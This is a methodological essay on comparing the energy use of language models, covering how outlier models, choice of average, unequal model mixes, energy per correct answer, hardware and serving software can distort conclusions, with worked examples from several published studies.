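CodeGemma and DeepSeek-Coder solved far more problems than their general-purpose counterparts, Gemma and DeepSeek-LLM. Energy per token hardly differed within either pair, but CodeGemma used about half as much energy in total as Gemma, and DeepSeek-Coder used 70% more than DeepSeek-LLM. The same pattern held for Java and Rust. Specialisation seems to have made CodeGemma's answers shorter and DeepSeek-Coder's longer. A study that averaged the two pairs could conclude that specialisation makes no difference to energy use, because the two effects would largely cancel.

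Two pairs of general and code models are too few to show how their energy use usually compares. Alizadeh and colleagues, in a study first submitted in 2024, concede that they lacked enough comparable pairs to draw strong conclusions about energy.

They tried to make up for this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of specialisation while holding size, precision and the number of tokens constant. It found no significant difference in energy use between code models and general ones. However, specialisation could change energy use mainly by changing how many tokens a model generates, and the regression holds that number constant. It therefore shows only that the two types use similar energy for the same amount of text. Their simpler test of total energy also found no significant difference, but it compares loose groups and has the problems described above.

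The 3.7-fold increase in energy use from thinking applies only to models that can run with thinking on or off. A model trained only for direct answers might use more or less energy than a thinking model with the feature disabled.

### When to drop a model

Al Mamun and Uddin excluded Qwen3:1.7B as an outlier because it exceeded a threshold of about 1,777 tokens per problem. They set the threshold by a common rule, the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. They also excluded Llama3.2:1B and StarCoder2:3B for malformed output. The remaining three general-purpose and five code-specialised models all had at least 7 billion parameters.

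There is a reasonable case for dropping Qwen3:1.7B, because with so few models, one extreme model can dominate its group's average. Developers can also turn thinking off, so the high figure may reflect a default setting more than the model itself.

The case against excluding Qwen3:1.7B as an outlier is stronger. Its tokens used real electricity and improved its accuracy, since it outperformed CodeLlama:34B, a model twenty times its size. Outlier rules are useful for finding faulty measurements, and nobody suggests that this measurement was faulty. The threshold also depends on which other models are in the study. If the researchers had included several more models that think at length, the quartiles would have risen and Qwen3:1.7B might have fallen within the threshold.

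They also applied the rule to tokens, although the study is about energy and emissions. Gemma3:27B was kept despite causing higher emissions than Qwen3:1.7B. Dropping Qwen3:1.7B, which had both many tokens and high emissions, probably made the link between tokens and emissions look weaker in the later analysis, where tokens explained only 41 to 52% of the variation in energy and emissions.

A better solution would have been to keep the model and add a second configuration with thinking off. In Zähl and colleagues' tests, the similarly small Qwen3.5-0.8B used 2,244 J per prompt with thinking and 319 J without, which is much closer to the 197 J of Llama3.2:1B and the 267 J of Gemma3:1B. Readers could then see both how much energy thinking uses and how the model compares when it answers directly.

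Al Mamun and Uddin tested StarCoder2:3B with DSPy, a framework that requires answers in labelled fields. The model failed to produce usable code in more than 90% of cases and answered one problem with a string of zeros. Such an answer takes very little energy, so the model could rank as the most efficient without solving anything.

Leaving it out of the ranking is therefore sensible, but a developer who uses the same framework would run into the same failures and might use extra energy on retries. Al Mamun and Uddin report the failure rates separately, but their data can't show whether the smallest models are bad at programming or only bad at DSPy's format. Running those models again with a plain prompt would help answer that.

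### Answers that never arrive

Missing answers are harder to notice than malformed ones because they leave nothing to inspect. In *Green AI*, typically one or two prompts were skipped per model, and the problem became more noticeable when prompts exceeded 16,000 tokens.

One or two prompts out of 300 can matter when the difference being measured is small. The researchers' regression put the 16-bit versions of the models only about 0.6 Wh above the 8-bit versions, on totals of around 50 Wh, a difference of just over 1%. An average prompt accounts for 0.33% of the total, so two skipped prompts would hide about half the difference, and two unusually long ones could reverse it.

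The researchers inspected the results by hand and left incomplete runs out when they calculated energy per token. This keeps those runs from distorting the per-token figures, but the remaining prompts may be easier than those that failed. Alizadeh and colleagues also found incomplete answers, which persisted after they adjusted the token limit.

A tester can catch the problem by comparing the number of prompts sent with the number of answers received for each model. The best remedy is to rerun the missing prompts. If they fail again, the tester can compare the models on the prompts that all of them completed and report the failures next to the result.

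### Setting the rules before the first run

The criteria for including models affect a study's conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues required many downloads, a reputable developer, a compatible file format and no more than 20 billion parameters. Zähl and colleagues mainly chose models that needed no more than 8 GiB of memory. Both sets of criteria are clear enough for others to apply and suit studies of models that people run on their own machines. But download counts build up over time and so favour older models, and a format requirement can exclude new designs that the software does not yet support.

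Researchers should write down these criteria, along with the rules for excluding a model, before they see any energy figures, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason to remove an inconvenient result. The exclusion rules should not depend on energy or token use. For example, researchers could exclude any model that gives a readable answer to fewer than half of the problems.

A study that compares categories of models needs several families and sizes in each category, and matched pairs wherever they exist. Adding a new family supports a general claim much more than adding a third variant of a family already in the study. If the budget allows only a few models, the researchers can compare them individually and make no claims about the categories.

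When researchers have to exclude a model, they should publish the main results both with and without it, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on that model.

The results table should also give the settings and failures for each configuration. An entry might read "Qwen3:1.7B, thinking on, cap 4,096 tokens, 12% truncated, 2 of 314 prompts skipped". From such entries, a reader could have seen at once why one Qwen3 model used 2,690 tokens per problem and another used about 86.

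## Averaging results over a category of models

Al Mamun and Uddin's warning about CodeLlama:34B concerns the aggregate result for code-specialised models. That group had six models at first and five after exclusions, so each one had a large weight in the aggregate.

Each model in a group of five has a one-fifth weight in the average, so if CodeLlama:34B's pass rate were 40 percentage points below the average of the other four, it would lower the group's pass rate by 8 points. CodeLlama:34B did perform badly for its size, solving fewer problems than even Qwen3:1.7B, so it probably makes code-specialised models look less accurate than most of them are. StarCoder2:3B, whose output was mostly malformed, also lowered the six-model average.

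CodeLlama:34B had ordinary emissions, though, at about 0.15 g of CO₂ per problem, roughly the same as Qwen3-Coder:30B. The outlier was Gemma3:27B, a general-purpose model, which caused 0.60 g. The eight models that stayed in the study averaged 0.21 g with direct prompting, so Gemma3:27B accounts for about 36% of their total, and the other seven average 0.16 g. (This assumes that its figure, like theirs, covers both problem collections.) If the two remaining general-purpose models were typical of those seven, the general group would average 0.31 g against 0.16 g for the code group. Code-specialised models would then appear to emit about half as much CO₂, entirely because of Gemma3:27B.

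The study's averages for prompting strategies have the same weakness. Self-consistency solved 1.8 percentage points more problems than chain-of-thought, averaged over eight models. The average would differ by that much if one model gained 14.5 points and the other seven stayed the same.

### What each average answers

Suppose category X contains five models, which use 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 1.90 Wh per task. Category Y contains three, which use 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 Wh. There are three common ways to average the values in each category. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by the number of models. The median is the middle value. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* values.

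| Wh per task | X | X without its fifth model | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

X looks worse than Y by the arithmetic mean and better by the other two. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for total energy when people use all the models equally. A company that spreads 1,000 tasks evenly over the models in X uses 600 Wh, against 450 Wh for Y. The fifth model accounts for 380 of the 600 Wh, which count toward the total even if that model is atypical. If the company uses some models more than others, it should weight each model by its share of the tasks. X then uses less energy than Y if the fifth model handles less than about 11% of them.

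The median describes a typical member of the category. Four of the five models in X use less energy than any model in Y, so X has the lower median. X's median would be the same if the fifth model used 19 Wh instead of 1.90 Wh, so it is a poor guide to total energy use.

The geometric mean compares categories by typical ratios. X's geometric mean is 11% lower than Y's. An extreme value still affects the geometric mean, but much less than it affects the arithmetic mean. The fifth model would have to use 3.44 Wh to make the two geometric means equal, but only 1.15 Wh to make the arithmetic means equal.

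Someone choosing a single model doesn't need these averages. The best choice on energy alone is the 0.20 Wh model, which is in X.

Real results are often lopsided in the same way. In Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, thinking raised the score by a median of 4.5 points but a mean of 6.3.

A published average can also change a great deal when one model's figure is corrected. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that the AI Energy Score project found reasoning models used 100 times more power on average. A day later, Fortune reported 30 times. A change of method may explain the difference, but correcting one figure could be enough. If twenty reasoning models average 100 units, correcting one of them from 1,430 units to 30 lowers the average to 30.

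### The dispute over the geometric mean

Computer engineers have argued about this choice since the 1980s, because they too wanted one number for a machine's speed on many programs. Fleming and Wallace showed in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the arithmetic mean gives contradictory answers when each result is a ratio to a reference machine.

When energy ratios are averaged with the arithmetic mean, the choice of baseline can change which model seems to use more energy. Suppose model A uses 1 Wh on a short task and 8 Wh on a long one, and model B uses 2 Wh and 4 Wh. Relative to A, B uses 2 times as much energy on the short task and 0.5 times as much on the long one. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 1.25, so B seems to use 25% more energy. Relative to B, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so A seems to use 25% more. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 with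 either baseline. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for normalized benchmark results, and their argument also applies to energy.

Smith (1988) objected to the geometric mean in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, arguing that a useful summary of speed should be proportional to the total time the work takes, which the geometric mean is not. In the example, A and B have the same geometric mean, although A uses 9 Wh for the two tasks and B uses 6 Wh. Smith recommended the arithmetic mean for times and the harmonic mean for rates, such as operations per second. SPEC nevertheless adopted the geometric mean for its processor benchmarks.

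Mashey (2004) argued in *War of the Benchmark Means* that the total is the right summary if the tester knows the workload. Mashey considered the geometric mean suitable if the programs are a sample from a wider population and the question is how two machines typically compare, provided the ratios are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Eeckhout (2024) later argued in *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* for replacing the geometric mean of speed ratios with a harmonic mean because the geometric mean has no physical meaning.

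Smith's objection to the geometric mean is strong for energy, because joules add up and someone pays for the total. But the mix of tasks in a benchmark is usually arbitrary. For example, 240 attempts at competition mathematics and 2,073 tool-use problems don't match anyone's real workload. The geometric mean is easier to justify in that case. It also suits matched pairs, where each result is already a ratio. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models in 16-bit and 8-bit precision and found that the 8-bit versions used 0.73 times as much energy by the geometric mean. That figure is a fair summary because the 8-bit version used less energy in 27 of the 28 pairs.

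Five models are too few to establish whether a category meets Mashey's condition. A tester who reports a geometric mean for a category should therefore also report the arithmetic mean and explain what each one measures.

### When the categories contain different sizes of model

Choosing a better average doesn't help if the two categories contain different mixtures of models. Suppose X and Y now each contain small and large models, as follows:

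| | Small models | Large models | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | One, at 0.20 Wh | Four, at 0.80 Wh each | 0.68 Wh |
| Y | Four, at 0.25 Wh each | One, at 1.00 Wh | 0.40 Wh |

X uses 20% less energy than Y at each size, but its overall mean is 70% higher because most of its models are large. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Y also has a lower median (0.25 Wh against 0.80 Wh) and a lower geometric mean. A fair comparison must hold size constant. Weighting the two sizes equally in both categories gives a mean of 0.50 Wh for X and 0.625 Wh for Y.

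The same reversal occurs in a table published by Husom, Goknil and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI*. They ran 28 variants of four small models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and measured its power with an external meter. The variants differed in numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. These are the average joules per response:

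| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 159.42 | 83.95 | 101.02 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 91.59 | 49.75 | 51.65 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Not tested | 107.00 | 113.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not tested | Not tested | 255.79 |
| Average | 125.51 | 80.23 | 130.54 |

In the bottom row, 3-bit models use 4% more energy on average than 16-bit models. But for the two models that ran at both precisions, the 3-bit versions used 37% and 44% less. The 3-bit average is high because it includes Gemma 2 2B, the largest and most energy-intensive model, which appears in no other column. The Raspberry Pi's 4 GB of memory ruled out some variants, and a memory limit tends to exclude large models at high precision.

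Husom and colleagues avoided this mistake and concluded from the individual models that lower precision saves energy. They also concluded that 4-bit versions generally use less energy than 3-bit ones. The individual models support this, but the bottom row exaggerates the difference. In that row, the 3-bit versions use 63% more energy than the 4-bit ones, while the difference is only 11% for the three models that ran at both precisions.

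Averages over different kinds of task can have a similar problem. In the same study, code answers averaged 162 tokens and used 1.94 J per token, while answers to reasoning puzzles averaged 15 tokens and used 11.92 J per token. Weighting the five sets of tasks equally gives an average of 6.43 J per token. Dividing total energy by total tokens gives roughly 3.4 J, because most of the tokens came from the code answers. The second figure is more appropriate for estimating the energy of a large volume of text with the same mixture of tasks.

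### Energy per correct answer

Many studies divide energy by the number of correct answers, so that a model gets no credit for being cheap and wrong. If a model uses $E$ per attempt and solves a fraction $p$ of the problems, the result is

$$E_{\text{correct}} = \frac{E}{p}$$

Energy per correct answer grows quickly as accuracy approaches zero. If three models each use 2 Wh per attempt, one that solves 80% of the problems uses 2.5 Wh per correct answer, one that solves 5% uses 40 Wh, and one that solves 1% uses 200 Wh.

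In Yang and Armour's tests on AIME, energy per correct answer ranged from 0.54 to 815 Wh. When they excluded configurations with less than 5% accuracy, the range narrowed to 0.54 to 50 Wh. The extreme values also depend heavily on luck. Each configuration made 240 attempts, four at each of 60 problems. One that used 3.4 Wh per attempt and got a single answer right would reach 815 Wh per correct answer, and a second lucky answer would halve that figure.

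Capable models still differ in energy use. Within every five-point band of accuracy from 40% to 90%, the most energy-intensive configuration used 12 to 36 times as much energy per correct AIME answer as the least intensive one. Some of this gap again comes from differences in hardware.

The problem is worst for software agents. In Tripathy and colleagues' study, only one combination of framework and model solved any tasks. It used 208 kJ per attempt and solved two tasks out of fifty, which works out to 5,210 kJ (1.45 kWh) per solved task. If it had solved three, the figure would have been 0.96 kWh. The other seven combinations solved nothing, so their energy per solved task is undefined. An average that skipped them would include only the one successful combination and leave out OpenHands, the framework that used the least energy (23 kJ per attempt, about a ninth as much).

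For a category, the order of the calculation matters too. In the first version of X and Y, suppose that every model solves 80% of the tasks except X's fifth, which solves 5% and uses 38 Wh per correct answer. If the tester calculates a figure for each model and then averages them, X uses 7.9 Wh per correct answer and Y uses 0.56. If the tester divides each category's total energy by its total number of correct answers, X uses 0.92 Wh and Y still uses 0.56. The second method gives the energy needed per correct answer across the whole category, while the first gives a figure for X that mostly reflects its fifth model.

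This may explain a discrepancy in Al Mamun and Uddin's results. They report carbon emissions per correct answer for each prompting strategy. For direct prompting, these figures are within about 3% of average emissions divided by average accuracy, but for ReAct they are higher. On the Ontario machine, ReAct averaged 0.230 g of CO₂ per problem and solved 58.06% of the problems, which gives 0.40 g per correct answer, but the reported figure is 0.68 g. On the Alberta machine, the same calculation gives 1.48 g, but the reported figure is 1.79 g.

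The gap would arise if they calculated the ratio for each model before averaging, and one or two models solved very few problems with ReAct. The gap changes the ranking of the strategies. In the reported figures, ReAct has the highest emissions per correct answer of all six strategies on the Alberta machine, but dividing the averages puts it below both self-consistency (1.72 g) and least-to-most (1.82 g).

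Yang and Armour plot score against energy in their main analysis rather than combining them into one figure, because a ratio can favour low-energy models that are bad at the task. A model that uses 0.02 Wh per attempt and solves 10% of the problems uses 0.2 Wh per correct answer, while one that uses 0.4 Wh per attempt and solves 80% uses 0.5 Wh. But using more electricity on the first model would not solve the other 90% of the problems.

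### Scales that one model can stretch

Some studies convert energy to a score between 0 and 1 before combining it with accuracy. The usual method is min–max scaling, which gives the most efficient model 1, the least efficient 0, and the rest a position in between:

$$\text{efficiency score} = 1 - \frac{E - E_{\min}}{E_{\max} - E_{\min}}$$

The two extreme models therefore set the scale for all the others. Among the eight models in X and Y, the one that uses 0.50 Wh scores 0.82. If the tester drops the 1.90 Wh model, the 0.50 Wh model scores 0 because it is now the worst, although it still uses 2.5 times as much energy as the best model.

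Mehditabar and colleagues rate models by combining scaled energy and scaled accuracy, and they list outliers that stretch these scales among the threats to their ratings. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Yi-Coder-9B used the most energy and stretched the energy scale, so 18 of the 22 models ended up in the top 40% of that scale, with few visible differences between many of them. Seed-Coder-8B stretched the accuracy scale even more, scoring 1 when the next-best model scored 0.58.

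One of the study's two rating methods measures how far each model is from a perfect score on both scales and sorts the distances into five classes. Without Seed-Coder-8B, the next-best model would score 1 for accuracy and the other models' accuracy scores would rise in proportion. Recalculating the ratings from the study's rounded scores moves ten of the other 21 models up one class, including Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which goes from 4 to 5.

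Removing each model in turn changed the ratings by an average of only 0.024 classes. Each of the 22 removals left 21 models to rate, so that average amounts to about 11 changes in 462 ratings. Nearly all of them probably came from removing Seed-Coder-8B. The models moved up together, so their order hardly changed and the ranking is sound. The labels are less reliable, and a buyer who sees "4 out of 5" is relying on the label. A study that removes models one at a time should report the largest change as well as the average.

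A tester can avoid the problem by using fixed reference points, either expressing each model's energy as a multiple of one named model's or choosing the ends of the scale before the first run.

### One benchmark that outweighs the others

A total over several benchmarks can depend heavily on one of them, just as a category average can depend heavily on one model. When Yang and Armour added up the energy for their seven benchmarks, LiveCodeBench typically contributed 25 to 29% of the total and was the largest part in 93 of 134 configurations. IFEval, a test of instruction following, contributed only 3 to 5%. LiveCodeBench also accounted for 27 to 36% of the variation between configurations. A ranking by total energy would therefore reflect long coding answers much more than short instructions.

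They used the geometric mean of the seven energies instead, which reduced the imbalance. Each benchmark then accounted for 9 to 20% of the variation, close to an equal share of 14%. If a tester doubles the number of coding problems, the sum gives coding twice the weight, but the geometric mean keeps the same ranking because the change multiplies every model's result by the same factor.

Choosing between the sum and the geometric mean hardly affected the ranking. The two orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.985 to 0.995, where 1 means identical order. With about 45 configurations per machine, a correlation of 0.985 means that a configuration typically moved by about two places. Leaving out any one benchmark also gave a correlation of at least 0.986.

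This is good evidence that the choice of average can matter less than it seems to. But the reasons for this result don't apply to a comparison of two small categories. Each configuration kept its own energy figure, so an extreme figure could affect only that configuration's place in the list. Energy use also often differed severalfold between configurations, and a model that used a lot of energy on one benchmark tended to use a lot on the others, so changing the weights of the benchmarks could do little more than reorder configurations with similar energy use.

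A comparison of X and Y, by contrast, ranks only two categories, and one model out of eight determines which comes first. Including more models would reduce that model's influence. If X contained forty models averaging 0.275 Wh plus the one at 1.90 Wh, its arithmetic mean would be 0.315 Wh, still well below Y's 0.45 Wh.

Two rankings can be very highly correlated and still differ at the top. For example, five efficient configurations lost their place there when Yang and Armour removed benchmarks one at a time.

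### Checking whether one model drives the result

The simplest check is to plot every model as its own point. No model in X uses close to 0.60 Wh, so a bar at that value wrongly suggests a category of moderately inefficient models. Five points would show four models close together and one far away. A logarithmic scale works best when energy varies by a factor of ten or more, because on a linear scale the efficient models are hard to tell apart.

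Next, the tester can leave out one model at a time and recalculate. Y's mean stays between 0.425 and 0.475 Wh whichever model is missing. X's arithmetic mean is higher than Y's, at 0.66 to 0.70 Wh, without the 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35 Wh model, but it falls to 0.275 Wh without the 1.90 Wh model. The claim that X uses more energy therefore depends on one model, and the study should name that model. This test identifies influential models, but being influential is not a reason to delete a model.

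Recomputing the average with one model left out may not reveal a problem when the category contains two extreme models, because the other one still distorts the average. Leaving out a whole family at a time, such as all the Qwen models, is a stricter test.

The bootstrap extends the idea by drawing five models at random from X and three from Y, with repeats allowed, and comparing the averages. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the comparison depends on which models happened to be in the study. For X and Y, the tester can calculate exactly how often each category has the lower mean. X has the lower mean whenever the draw omits the 1.90 Wh model, which happens with probability (4/5)⁵, or 33%, and the higher mean otherwise. Y therefore has the lower mean only 67% of the time, which is weak support for calling it the more efficient category. The middle 95% of X's bootstrap means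 run from about 0.24 to 1.26 Wh.

In their 2,000 draws, Yang and Armour instead resampled questions and shifted energies, which tests how measurement and scoring errors affect the results for a fixed set of models. Repeated runs of one model likewise make its figure more precise but give no information about the other models in its category.

With so few models, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. It resamples only the models in the study, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that a sixth model in X would use 5 Wh. It also assumes that the models are independent, although two models from one developer may share training data and tendencies such as giving long answers. Resampling model families instead of individual models accounts for this dependence, but only if the study has enough families.

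Every category average should appear with the number of models behind it. Al Mamun and Uddin's later analyses cover eight models, five for code and three general, and there are 56 ways to divide eight models into groups of those sizes. If all five code models had used less energy than all three general ones, a two-sided test based on ranks would give a p-value of 2/56, or 3.6%, just under the usual 5% threshold. With one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, it would be 7.1%. A comparison of eight models can therefore show a difference between the categories only if the two barely overlap.

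Reliably detecting a 30% difference between categories takes about 170 models per category, according to the formula used earlier for repeated runs, if the standard deviation of energy use within each category equals the mean. The variation in X is larger than that. Few categories contain 170 models worth testing. Matched pairs need far fewer models because differences in size and family largely cancel within each pair.

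A study can also describe a category by counting how many of its members meet a criterion instead of averaging them, so an extreme model counts once however much energy it uses. Yang and Armour's list of efficient configurations included 15 of the 40 without thinking and 6 of the 42 with thinking. The most accurate configuration on each of the three reference machines used thinking, but on each machine a configuration without thinking scored within five points of it and used a quarter to a sixth of the energy.

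## Carrying results to other hardware, software and model architectures

Suppose model A uses 2 Wh per task on the tester's GPU and model B uses 3 Wh. A reader with a different GPU may want to know how much energy A will use there, how many times as much B will use, or only which will use less. If the models use 1.2 and 1.8 Wh on the reader's GPU, the absolute figures have changed but the ratio is still 1.5. If they use 1.2 and 1.4 Wh, the ratio has fallen to 1.17 and only the ranking is the same. If they use 1.4 and 1.2 Wh, the ranking has changed too.

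### The same models on four machines

Yang and Armour served 47 configurations on four platforms that could each give a model about 96 GB of memory. GPU energy differed by a factor of three to four between the extremes:

| Platform | GPU energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GB10 | 0.53–0.62 | Much lower power, but longer runs |
| GH200 | 0.61–0.77 | Shorter runs |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | Reference |
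| Two RTX A6000s | 1.9–2.2 | Longer runs |

(The GB10's advantage disappears when the reading covers its whole package.)

The ranking of the 47 configurations was nearly the same on every platform. Each platform's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on the RTX PRO 6000, which means that a configuration typically moved by about two places. The list of efficient configurations also differed by at most one member across platforms.

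One reason is that the models differed so much in energy use. On the RTX PRO 6000, Granite-4.2-30B with thinking used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without it, and none of these hardware changes could reverse a gap that large. Two models 10% apart could easily swap ranks without lowering the correlation much.

The energy ratios between models were less stable than their ranking. The range for each platform in the table comes from differences in numerical precision. On the GH200, relative energy was 0.61 for one number format and 0.77 for another, so the ratio between two models in different formats could shift by up to 26% from one machine to the other.

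Some of this comes from software. The A6000 has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so vLLM ran substitute code on it. The GH200 used FlashAttention-3, while the other three platforms used FlashAttention-2. vLLM also admitted up to 1,024 requests at once on the GH200 and RTX PRO 6000 but 256 on the other two. People would normally run these machines this way, but the table therefore compares combinations of hardware and software rather than chips alone.

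All four platforms use NVIDIA hardware and ran the same version of vLLM under constant heavy load, and every model fitted in memory. Rankings are less reliable when memory differs more. Chung and colleagues compared the H100 (80 GB) with the newer B200 (180 GB). They limited the typical time between tokens to 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds. For each limit and GPU type, they chose the set-up that met the limit with the least energy.

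The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%, but the differences ranged from 82% less to 53% more. If one model were at each end of that range, moving from the H100 to the B200 would change the ratio of their energy use by a factor of 8.5. This extreme case mostly reflects the effect of a strict time limit, since the two results came under different limits. With Qwen 3 30B-A3B, a single B200 could process only 64 requests at once within the 50-millisecond limit, which left much of the chip unused, while two H100s handled 128 and used less energy.

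### A laptop against three GPUs

There is less evidence from other kinds of hardware. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026) ran four models on three machines with NVIDIA GPUs, and on a laptop and a virtual machine that had only Intel processors. The models ranged from GPT-2 (132 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model processed short extracts from books one at a time and generated ten tokens after each.

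For GPT-2, both machines without a GPU generated more tokens per joule than any machine with one. The laptop kept its lead for Qwen3, with 752 million parameters, and Gemma 3, with 4 billion, and lost it only for Llama. The small models were too small to use a large GPU fully, and even with Llama the A100 reached only 65% utilisation.

When the researchers processed 831 extracts at once on the server's L4 GPU, its efficiency on Gemma rose 38-fold and passed the laptop's. The laptop's initial lead therefore isn't good evidence that laptops are more efficient in general.

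CodeCarbon's assumptions also favoured the laptop. It estimated memory power at 0.375 W per gigabyte, which came to 192 W for the server's 512 GB and 6 W for the laptop's 16 GB. The L4 GPU is rated at only 72 W, and a 4-billion-parameter model needs only a small part of the memory in either machine. CodeCarbon couldn't read the processor's energy counters on the virtual machine, so the result for that machine relies on an assumed processor power of 17 W.

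Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues conclude that energy efficiency is consistent enough across hardware to be worth publishing. Each model's tokens per joule differed by less than a factor of 100 between machines, while GPT-2 and Llama differed by a factor of about 10,000 on the virtual machine. These results support ranking GPT-2 ahead of Llama on almost any computer, but they don't help much in choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models whose efficiency differs by 20%.

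A fair comparison of chips from different makers also requires running the same model on each. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt is for its own hardware, and outsiders can't run Gemini on a GPU for comparison.

### Energy and emissions in two provinces

Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues ran the same models on the same problems in Alberta and Ontario. With chain-of-thought prompting on MBPP+, the Ontario machine used 0.634 Wh per problem against Alberta's 0.297 Wh, an increase of 113.5%, but its emissions were 78% lower. Emissions are energy multiplied by the carbon intensity of the grid, which is the amount of CO₂ released per unit of electricity:

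$$\frac{\text{Ontario emissions}}{\text{Alberta emissions}} = \frac{0.634}{0.297} \times \frac{0.065}{0.627} = 2.13 \times 0.104 = 0.22$$

The second fraction compares CodeCarbon's carbon intensities, in kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour. Alberta gets much of its electricity from fossil fuels, while Ontario relies mainly on nuclear and hydroelectric power. At these values, the Ontario machine could use 9.6 times as much energy as the Alberta machine and emit the same amount of CO₂. Its low emissions therefore don't show that its hardware is efficient. On Alberta's grid, it would have emitted about 0.40 g per problem, more than twice as much as the Alberta machine.

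CodeCarbon's outdated grid data can distort carbon comparisons between provinces, though not within one. If Alberta's true carbon intensity is 31% lower than CodeCarbon's figure and Ontario's is unchanged, Ontario's advantage shrinks from 78% to about 68%.

The Alberta and Ontario machines had different GPUs (an A100 and an L40S, respectively) and different processors (a Xeon Silver rated at 150 W and a Xeon Gold rated at 225 W). CodeCarbon's total includes the processor and memory, so the difference in energy cannot be attributed to the GPUs alone. The Ontario runs also averaged 7% more tokens, although this explains only a small part of the gap. The L40S's slower memory probably lengthened the runs, which would have raised the energy used by every other component.

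The researchers could have found the GPU's share by reporting its energy separately from the CodeCarbon total. Testing each GPU in the same host computer would have been better, because then only the GPU would change.

In the study, the six prompting strategies ranked similarly by energy use on both machines, with thirteen of the fifteen pairs in the same order. This ranking can be inferred from their average emissions because emissions are proportional to energy within a province. Self-consistency used 4.9 times as much energy as chain-of-thought in Alberta and 5.2 times as much in Ontario.

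The two pairs of prompting methods that changed order used similar amounts of energy. Chain-of-thought used 8% more energy than direct prompting in Alberta and 7% less in Ontario. ReAct used 16% less than least-to-most in Alberta and 11% more in Ontario.

### Models that do not fit in the GPU's memory

A ranking can change abruptly on a GPU with less memory. Serving software can keep some of a model's parameters in the computer's main memory and send them to the GPU as needed, which is called offloading. Ollama does this automatically, so a tester may not notice.

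On a GH200, Yang and Armour tested two models with some of their parameters offloaded to main memory, 57% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 91% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The models used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as expected. These ratios are approximate because the researchers estimated the expected energy from a trend line through seven smaller models that fitted on the GPU, rather than running the same two models fully in GPU memory. However, choosing a different set of reference models changed only the lower end of the range, from 1.8 to 1.5.

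These figures leave out the extra energy used by the main memory and the processor. For the offloaded models, the whole module used 1.4 to 1.5 times the GPU's energy, compared with 1.1 to 1.25 times for models that fitted. Including the memory and processor brings the penalty to roughly 2 to 10 times.

An ordinary PC would probably do worse than the GH200, which has an unusually fast link between its processor and GPU. The offloaded parameters needed about 180 to 330 GiB per second, several times what a standard connection can carry. Running out of main memory as well is even worse. On the laptop and virtual machine that Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues tested, efficiency fell sharply for the larger models because the computer had to keep fetching data that did not fit in memory.

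Offloading part of a model from GPU memory hardly affects its answers, so a tester can't detect it from accuracy scores. Testers should record how much of each model is in GPU memory, and a reader with a smaller card should check that the recommended model fits before trusting the ranking.

### Changing the serving software

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) identified 200 serving engines, the programs that load a model, schedule requests and run the calculations. They ran five models on one H100 with five popular engines and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's Transformers library. They held the parameters, 16-bit precision and prompts constant, sent one request at a time, and made each model always pick its most probable next token.

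Scores still differed between inference engines by up to 16.6 percentage points, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solving 78.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems in Transformers but only 61.9% in Ollama. If the energy per attempt stayed the same, the lower score alone would raise energy per correct answer by 27%. Pape and colleagues attribute such gaps to the engines' default settings and to small numerical differences, which can change one token and then every token after it.

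They did not report energy, but the difference in answer length suggests that energy use would have changed too. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same model's answers were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama than in Transformers. Solovyeva and Castor measured about 5 J per token for several models of this size on an A10, also with one request at a time. At that rate, generating 9,000 tokens would use about 45 kJ, or 12.5 Wh.

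The ranking of models was much steadier than their scores. It matched the ranking from Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, and the exception involved two models only 2.5 points apart. Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues used Ollama, while Yang and Armour used vLLM, so the accuracy and answer lengths they measured might differ even for the same model on the same GPU.

Settings within one engine also affect energy use. Zine and colleagues changed three vLLM options: the attention code, prefix caching, and chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. Depending on the model and task, the median energy of the different combinations varied by up to 38.8%. The attention code had a significant effect in 24 of 25 tests, prefix caching in 18, and chunked prefill in only two.

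No combination of options was best in every case. Prefix caching usually saved energy, but it raised the energy use of Llama-3B on a set of coding conversations. The options also changed some test scores, although they should affect only speed. On a test with long documents, Qwen-4B scored 0.37 to 0.43 with FlashInfer and 0.20 to 0.35 with the other two versions of the attention code. The test had only 30 questions, so a difference of 0.1 is three answers, but the gap was consistent over repeated runs.

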